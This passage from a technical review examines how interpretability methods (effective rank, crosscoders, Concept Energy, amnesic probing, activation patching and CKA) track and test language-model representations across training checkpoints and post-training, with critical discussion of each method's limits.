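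Li and colleagues' own model of the mechanism strengthens this objection. They trained a small linear network to sort inputs into classes and reproduced all three phases only when some classes were more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes. The common classes separated first. Because strong directions grow faster than weak ones, much of the later information went into directions that were already dominant, which lowered the effective rank. The compression disappeared when they made the classes equally common or widened the representation.

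This is a plausible explanation for the phases in language models, where some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary has many more tokens than the layer has dimensions. But the small network was not trained on word sequences, so expansion followed by compression can occur without short phrases or long-range dependencies to learn.

The correlations with SciQ accuracy are also hard to interpret. Across checkpoints, accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank in all six models (−0.62 to −0.89). Yet accuracy also improved during the expansion, when effective rank was rising. Any two quantities that drift over the same run tend to correlate, and Li and colleagues calculated their very small p-values as if successive checkpoints were independent.

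When Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from Pythia-1B's representations, SciQ accuracy went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 22.5%, roughly chance level for questions with four options. The directions in which variance concentrates during compression are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for this task. They conclude that the model needs the full range of directions, and they describe their findings as mainly correlational.

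The same geometric change can also accompany different kinds of training. In a model that had finished pretraining, effective rank rose when the developers trained it on example answers and on human preferences, and fell when they rewarded it for verifiably correct answers. Li and colleagues link the rise during training on example answers to the memorisation of instructions, and the rise during pretraining to the memorisation of short phrases.

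A crosscoder is a separate network that learns a dictionary of features, each active on only a few inputs, and uses it to reconstruct the activations of several checkpoints at once. Because the checkpoints share the dictionary, researchers can follow a single feature from one to the next. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints and used an attribution score to divide each feature's influence among them. One feature responded to the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", and its influence was split 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 over three checkpoints. Such fragment detectors faded, while detectors for grammatical patterns emerged and had strengthened by 286 billion tokens.

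Researchers interpret a crosscoder's features after training it, from the texts that activate them most, so they don't need to list properties in advance as they would for a probe. The method worked less well when the checkpoints were far apart. More features never activated, and replacing the real activations with reconstructed ones raised the language model's loss by about 0.35, compared with less than 0.2 in most other cases. A feature missing from the dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

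### Predicting probe scores from geometry

Geometry might indicate where a probe will do well, even if it does not identify content. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested this across the layers of 25 finished models in *Reading Between the Layers*. They scored each layer without labels, combining effective rank, the fit of a power law, measures of stability and local dimension, and a mild preference for layers about four-fifths of the way through the network. They then chose the highest-scoring layer for probing.

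On BERT-like models, the chosen layer was among the three best for probing in 52% of cases, compared with 39% for the last layer, a common default. The choice improved the average score by 1.20 points, or 40% of the 3.00 points available from always picking the best layer. Some of that gain came from a preference for a certain depth, which was based on earlier probing results rather than geometry. Without that preference, the gain was 0.73 points. Effective rank alone gained 0.45 points, and the participation ratio did worse than choosing the last layer.

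For models that predict the next token, as Pythia and OLMo do, the full index gained only 0.11 points. Batra and colleagues tested only four such models, on multiple-choice questions. They also compared layers of finished models rather than checkpoints, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. Their index favours layers with a higher effective rank, but in the runs that Li and colleagues followed, SciQ accuracy was higher at checkpoints with a lower effective rank. Batra and colleagues acknowledge that geometry does not guarantee that a probe can separate the classes.

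### Concept Energy

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar, Belkin and Warstadt asked whether the training loss becomes sensitive to a concept before a probe's score rises. They measured this separately for each concept, layer and checkpoint, using 19 checkpoints each of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B and 12 concepts: five word statistics (such as how common a token is), four syntactic properties and three semantic ones.

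1. Train a linear probe for the concept. Its weights define a concept subspace with $k$ dimensions and an orthonormal basis $U$. For a property with $C$ classes, $k$ is $C-1$, and for a word statistic it is 1.
2. Run the model on ordinary text. At each of $N$ sampled positions, compute the gradient $g$ of the next-token loss with respect to the layer's activation vector. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change in the activations would raise the loss fastest.
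3. Average the products $gg^\top$ to obtain the average gradient outer product (AGOP), and find the share $\pi$ of it that lies in the concept subspace.
4. Compare this share with $k/d$, the average share for a random subspace of the same size in a layer of $d$ neurons.
5. Repeat the calculation for a control probe with randomly assigned labels, and subtract.

In symbols,

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum g g^\top, \qquad \pi = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(U^\top G\, U)}{\mathrm{Tr}(G)}, \qquad E = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d},$$

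$$\text{Concept Energy} = E_{\text{real}} - E_{\text{control}}.$$

A Concept Energy of 1 means that the concept subspace's share is twice the control's. In Pythia-410M, the median Concept Energy for part of speech was 0.38 from step 64 on, so its share was about 30% larger than the control's. The share was twice the control's for token frequency, but only about 6% larger for a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree.

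As in selectivity, the control discounts what a probe can achieve by recognising individual words, since the loss may be sensitive to the directions that identify words anyway. It also makes the measure less dependent on how well the probe fits. With a sixty-fourth of the training data, the peak for part of speech tripled without the control but barely changed with it.

Probe scores mostly rose and then levelled off. Concept Energy often peaked and declined, and about 45% of its curves for individual layers had more than one peak. Concept Energy can therefore show changes in the loss's sensitivity to a concept after probe scores have levelled off.

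The same probes supply both the concept subspace and the decodability curve, so the geometric measure is not independent of the probes. To check whether this overlap affected the timing for part of speech, Wang and colleagues computed Concept Energy from probes trained on one half of the data and decodability from probes trained on the other half. The two events still coincided. The result still depends on probes, and if a probe picks up a correlate of the concept, the measure describes the correlate.

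High Concept Energy also does not show that training is pushing the representation in a particular direction. The product $gg^\top$ is the same for $g$ and $-g$, so opposite gradients at different positions add up instead of cancelling. Wang and colleagues warn against citing the measure as evidence that a model uses a concept.

### How the definition of an event changes the order

To say that one change came before another, researchers have to reduce each curve to a single training step. Suppose a probe's score rises from zero towards its maximum as $1 - e^{-t/1000}$, where $t$ is the training step. The rise is steepest at step 0 on a linear time scale and at step 1,000 on a logarithmic one, which Wang and colleagues use. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report when scores pass 90% of their maximum, which happens here at about step 2,300. Liu and colleagues emphasise 97%, which the score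 reaches at about step 3,500. The steps they would report for this curve differ by a factor of up to 3.5.

A learning threshold set as a percentage of the best score can also give meaningless results. On one of the reasoning tasks, RoBERTa scored highest before any training, so the task would count as learned at step 0.

Wang and colleagues tried three definitions of Concept Energy. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 12, in which the energy event came before, at the same time as, or after the steepest rise in decodability. They treated events less than half a checkpoint interval apart as simultaneous.

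| Energy event | Pythia-410M: before / together / after | Pythia-1B: before / together / after |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total area under the curve | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Their main conclusion, that changes in the loss's geometry generally come first, is based on the top row. They chose the first peak because their hypothesis concerns the first time the loss becomes sensitive to a concept. This is reasonable, but it favours an early date for any curve with several peaks, including peaks that come from noise. Part of speech was the only concept with a single peak in every layer of both models. It was also the only concept whose energy event never preceded the rise in decodability. The two coincided in the smaller model, and the energy event came later in the larger one.

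The half-area definition has the opposite bias, because Concept Energy often stays positive long after its first peak, which pushes the halfway point later. Comparing a peak with a steepest rise is also conservative in one respect, since a curve that rises and falls peaks only after its steepest rise. For some concepts, the order is the same under all three definitions. For verb meanings in Pythia-410M, even the half-area point came before the rise in decodability in 20 of 24 layers. The evidence supports an early energy peak for some concepts, but not a general rule that the loss's geometry changes first.

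Wang and colleagues also compared these events with behaviour, using subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M. The probe predicted whether a verb would be singular or plural from the text before it, in sentences where nouns of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. The behavioural test measured how often the model preferred a grammatical sentence to one with the wrong verb form. Decodability rose fastest at step 297, Concept Energy first peaked at step 357, and behaviour improved fastest at step 1,414.

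These figures are approximate. Step 1,414 is the logarithmic midpoint between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the other two figures are averages over layers. Steps 297 and 357 count as simultaneous under the study's criterion, so an ordinary probe gave as much advance notice of the change in behaviour as Concept Energy did.

Even that advance notice may partly reflect a shortcut. A rule that looks only at the last word before the verb predicts the verb's number correctly 84.7% of the time, so some of the probe's early rise could have come from information about that word. The probe reached 93% only after about 1,000 steps, close to when behaviour improved.

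Information can stay decodable from a model's layers while the model's predictions change. The predictions of Pythia-410M came closest to plain token frequencies at step 256, then moved away as the model made more use of context. A probe could still decode token frequency from the layers long afterwards, so its flat curve was correct.

### Seeds and missing checkpoints

Most of these results come from one training run per model. The Concept Energy study averaged over three probe seeds but used only one run of each Pythia size. All Pythia sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. The three phases of effective rank have better support because they also appeared in OLMo-2, which was trained on different data. Probe scores differed only slightly across the five BERT runs of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, which suggests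 that the broad shape of a probe curve depends little on the seed, though the first peak of a noisier measure may be less stable.

The spacing of checkpoints limits what any of these methods can detect. Chiang and colleagues tested ALBERT's knowledge of facts every 50,000 steps, which is too infrequent to show how quickly it gained or lost a fact between tests. The step count roughly doubles from one to the next of the 19 Pythia checkpoints, so they cover the first thousand steps well but later steps sparsely. No checkpoint falls between steps 64,000 and 128,000, which is 45% of the run, so the curve would miss a peak in Concept Energy that rose and fell in that interval.

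## Interventions that test whether the network uses what is measured

Probes and geometric measures, including Concept Energy, do not show whether a network uses a property, since later layers may not depend on it. Interventions test for use by altering the activations partway through a computation and running the rest of the network on the altered values.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, built such a test on ordinary linear probes and applied it to BERT. For part of speech it works like this:

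1. Train a linear probe on the layer's activation vectors. Its weight matrix $W$ picks out the directions from which it reads the property.
2. Remove those directions by multiplying every vector $h$ by $P = I - W^{+}W$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$. Since $WPh = 0$, the probe now gives every word the same scores.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its directions too. Stop when a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label.
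4. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of the network and measure how often it predicts the right word.
5. Repeat step 4 after removing the same number of random directions instead.

The random removal is a control because any large deletion might harm the network. As another control, Elazar and colleagues appended the correct labels to the altered vectors and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the labels is enough to explain the damage.

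The table gives results for BERT's last layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
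| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase far more accurately than guessing would (59%), yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction, so the output layer evidently did not depend on it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, but with so few properties, only a correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been statistically significant.

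The layers where a probe is most accurate are not always those where removing the probed property does the most harm. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word to be predicted, probes identified coarse part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing it did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. The damage also varied by part of speech. Removing this information from the last layer cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%.

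### What else removal deletes

The random removal for grammatical dependencies left only 30 of a BERT layer's 768 dimensions, which explains why it did almost as much harm as the targeted removal.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of three properties. BERT predicted 8.7% of words correctly after the targeted removal of dependencies, compared with 4.7% after the random removal. The procedure had called for removing 779 directions. Removing that many random directions erases all 768 dimensions, while the probes' directions can overlap and leave some of the space intact. The targeted removal therefore could not do more harm than the control.

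They then tried two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average vector for that class and the average for all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. For dependencies, each method needed to remove only 41 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE, while removing 41 random directions barely affected it. BERT does seem to use something tied to grammatical dependencies, but accuracy drops by 7 to 15 points rather than the original 87.

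More precise removal still cannot separate a property from its correlates. Suppose that the two-neuron layer carries part of speech $y$ and word frequency $u$, and that nouns tend to be common words, so that $y$ and $u$ correlate at 0.6. Once all linear information about $y$ has gone, everything left is uncorrelated with $y$, and no such quantity can explain more than

$$1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$$

of the variance in $u$. A network that relied on frequency alone would get worse, and the experiment would suggest that it had been using part of speech.

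The random control does not detect this error, because random directions have no special connection with frequency. The control with restored labels does not detect it either, because the part of frequency that survives is $u - 0.6y$, and a retrained output layer can add $0.6y$ back from the labels to recover frequency exactly. Elazar and colleagues warn that their probes may rely on any feature that correlates with the labels.

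An intervention can also change a property's value instead of deleting the property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) compared the two approaches on BERT's choice of verb form. In "the boy with the keys", the verb must agree with "boy", and the number of "keys" is irrelevant. Separately trained probes measured how thoroughly each intervention altered the number of the subject and how little it disturbed the number of the other noun. Every method involved a tradeoff between these two aims, and none was reliable at all layers. But at every layer, switching singular to plural was more reliable than deleting the distinction, and the more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's answers. Because these checks relied on probes, they could have missed information that BERT uses in a form the probes don't detect.

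### Patching activations between checkpoints

Activation patching can locate the activations responsible for a difference between two checkpoints. Researchers run the same prompt through both checkpoints and save the activations of one, the donor. They then rerun the other, the recipient, replacing its activations at a chosen layer and chosen words with the donor's. If the recipient now answers as the donor does, the replaced activations were responsible for the difference. The method suits checkpoints of a single model because their activations largely share the same axes.

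Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used patching to study post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. The main task was to judge whether a German text had a human or an AI author. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions and scored both probes and answers by

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC}),$$

where AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random AI text above a random human one, and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Chance is 0, and a negative value means that the ranking runs the wrong way.

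Probes placed two-thirds of the way through the networks reached a median $d'$ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near or below chance, and post-training lowered their $d'$ by 0.34 on average.

To find out whether the representation had changed, Laubrock trained probes on one checkpoint and tested them on the other. At the words of the text, $d'$ fell by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average drop in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9.

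Patching gave similar results in the two models Laubrock tested this way, Apertus 1.5 and OLMo 2. The donor and recipient were the base model and the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. The table shows the $d'$ of the recipient's answers on textbook summaries. The patched values are for layer 16 of 32, except for the two ranges, which cover 12 layers.

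| Recipient | Unpatched | Donor's activations at the text | Donor's activations after the text | Donor, unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 | −0.04 |
| Apertus, fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| OLMo 2, base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

Replacing the activations at the text made little difference, but replacing the later ones, at the question and the answer cue, moved each recipient's score nearly to the donor's or past it. The overshoots warrant some caution because small disturbances can easily reorder near-chance judgments.

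Two results indicate that the stable probe score reflects the network rather than an insensitive probe, which was the criticism in 2018. First, the same kind of probe detected a large change at the last position. Second, swapping the activations at the text from layer 14 onwards, a test that involves no probe, left the answers almost unchanged. By the middle layers, the difference lay in how later positions took up information about the text.

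This conclusion is weaker for the lower layers. In Apertus, activations at the text carried between 22% and 64% of the difference at several layers up to layer 12. The probe scores did not reflect this, but most were already at their maximum on the textbook summaries. The chat messages are a better test because the scores had room to change, and the largest loss there was 0.16. A patch at layer 16 also cannot undo the effect of information that later positions have already taken from the text in lower layers.

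In the Gemma 3 models, the probes transferred well even though post-training changed the geometry of the activations. CKA between base and post-trained activations at the text had a median of about 0.8 and fell as low as 0.42. Laubrock did not patch these models on the authorship task, so it is unknown whether the geometric change affected their answers.

### When a perfect probe hides a change

Laubrock's other main task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Post-training improved the models' answers. Supervised fine-tuning raised OLMo 2's $d'$ from 0.80 to 3.36 and Apertus's from −0.88 to 4.54, the maximum. A probe refitted to each model at the last position scored 4.54 for both base models and both final models, so its score did not reflect the improvement.

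A different use of probes did reveal it. Laubrock trained a probe on simple affirmative statements and applied it to the negated ones at the same checkpoint. With fine-tuning, its $d'$ rose from −1.28 to 0.69 in OLMo 2 and from −1.43 to 3.05 in Apertus. In the base models, the probe's direction indicated whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After fine-tuning, it came closer to indicating whether the whole statement was true.

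In OLMo 2, the representation of the statement had also changed. Giving the base model the fine-tuned activations at the statement alone, at layer 12, produced 82% of the improvement. The corresponding figure for Apertus never exceeded 23%. In OLMo 2, therefore, the idea that post-training changes only how the network uses its representations fits authorship much better than negation.

Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added judgments of who wrote a news text.

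| Added judgments | Answers, newspaper articles | Answers, chat messages | Loss in probe transfer at the last position, newspaper articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Correct labels | 2.18 | −0.58 | 2.09 |
| Random labels | −0.06 | −0.21 | 0.86 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on newspaper articles but pushed its accuracy on chat messages below chance, because the features that mark AI writing differ between the two. A probe for news authorship, fitted to the base model, ranked the chats in much the same order as the fine-tuned model's answers did (correlation 0.68). Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to answer from a signal it already represented. Fine-tuning on random labels considerably reorganised the representations at the last position, which produces the answer, without changing the answers on newspaper articles.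 A large change at that position therefore need not affect the answer.

### Decodable relations that models fail to report

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) compared what probes could read from language models with what the models could state in their answers about technical drawings. They gave eight models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, text listing the coordinates of the shapes in a sketch. Linear probes classified the relation between two shapes as one of eight types, such as parallel or tangent. Other probes classified whether the whole sketch had too few constraints to fix the shapes in place, just enough, or more than needed. They repeated both tests on untrained copies of the models with random weights. Scores are macro-F1, which averages an accuracy-like score over the classes and has a maximum of 1.

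| Probe task | Chance | Untrained copies | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two shapes | 0.125 | 0.475–0.546 | 0.678–0.720 |
| Status of the whole sketch | 0.333 | 0.676–0.690 | 0.718–0.739 |

Pretraining raised the score for the status of the sketch by only 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.17 to 0.22 for the relations. Without the untrained copies for comparison, the models would seem to have learned the status of the sketch at least as well as the relations.

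The models scored between 0.028 and 0.344 when prompted to name the relation, while probes on the same pairs scored between 0.683 and 0.725. Mistral-7B gave the same answer 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's bias toward particular labels raised the models' scores only to between 0.142 and 0.380.

The comparison favours the probes, which learned from thousands of labelled pairs per relation while the models received no examples. To make it fairer, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on 400 labelled pairs. The models' scores rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699, slightly above the 0.611–0.627 of probes trained on the same pairs. A conventional classifier trained on the raw coordinates of those pairs reached at most 0.484, so the models' activations made the relations easier to learn than the coordinates did. Much of the original gap therefore arose because the models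 had not connected the relations to the requested answers. However, fine-tuning can also alter the representations, so this result does not prove that the missing connection explains the whole gap.

Their interventions are less informative about whether the model uses the information. In one, they added noise to a shape's input and then restored its clean activations at layer 4, which recovered the probe's original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. Because the experiment measured the probe's prediction, it shows that the information reaches the probed layer, but not that the model uses it to answer.

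In another intervention, Liang and colleagues targeted the models' answers by steering, which meant pushing activations along the average difference between unrelated and parallel pairs. At the strongest setting, at most 7.0% of answers switched to "parallel", and random directions switched about as many. This is only weak evidence that the models do not use the relation, because a single direction shared by all drawings may be too crude to control a relation that depends on two shapes at once.

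### Changing geometry without changing function

The same kind of test can be applied to representation metrics by altering a layer's geometry and checking whether the output changes. In the two-layer linear networks of Braun and colleagues, the second layer $W_2$ can undo any invertible map $Q$ of the hidden layer:

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1).$$

Take the two-neuron layer once more, with part of speech $y$ in one neuron and an uncorrelated frequency signal $u$ in the other, and let the network output $y$. Its output weights are then $(1, 0)$. Now choose

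$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 Q^{-1} = (1, -1).$$

The hidden layer becomes $(y + u,\; u)$, and the output is $(y + u) - u = y$, exactly as before.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Network output | $y$ | $y$ |
| New linear probe for part of speech | 100% | 100% |
| CKA with the part-of-speech labels | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| CKA with the original layer | 1 | 0.80 |

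A probe fitted before the change and kept fixed would also fail on some words, because the neuron it reads now has a value of 0 for both "newt" and "eat". If these were successive checkpoints, CKA and the old probe would both register a change that made no difference to what the network does.

Conversely, changing only the output weights from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ makes the network output word frequency instead of part of speech.

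Nonlinear networks can also have different hidden activations and still assign the same labels. Braun and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce representations like the elephant. In the small example, the transformed version has larger activations and output weights, so training that favours small weights would tend not to produce it. The construction proves that a network's function does not determine the geometry of its representations, but it gives little evidence of how much that geometry varies in practice between networks with the same function. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that, in a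 family of models that includes standard language models, two models can assign nearly the same probabilities to every output and still have dissimilar representations.

An earlier experiment found a mismatch in unaltered networks. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. To choose a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. It can do so by computing the nesting depth at each position in the first layer, then looking back in the second layer for a bracket of the same depth. Friedman and colleagues therefore compared the vectors that the second layer uses for this search.

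Three networks were trained at each of five widths. Wider networks had higher CKA with others of the same width, but they agreed less often about which bracket came next on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. The widest networks had the highest CKA throughout training but ended up agreeing least. All the networks were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets at depths seen in training, so a test limited to those depths would have missed the disagreement.

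The choice of vectors was part of the problem. CKA between the outputs of the second layer's feedforward block followed the networks' agreement more closely than CKA between the search vectors did. The exact trends are uncertain because there were only three networks per width.

*Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* tested the metrics themselves by disabling parts of a network, then measuring how much its performance dropped and how much linearly decodable information was lost. Every similarity metric in the study tracked the loss of decodable information better than the loss of performance. Procrustes distance and CKA did better on average than regularised forms of CCA. The overall result fits the proof by Harvey and colleagues that CKA and CCA are averages over linear readouts.
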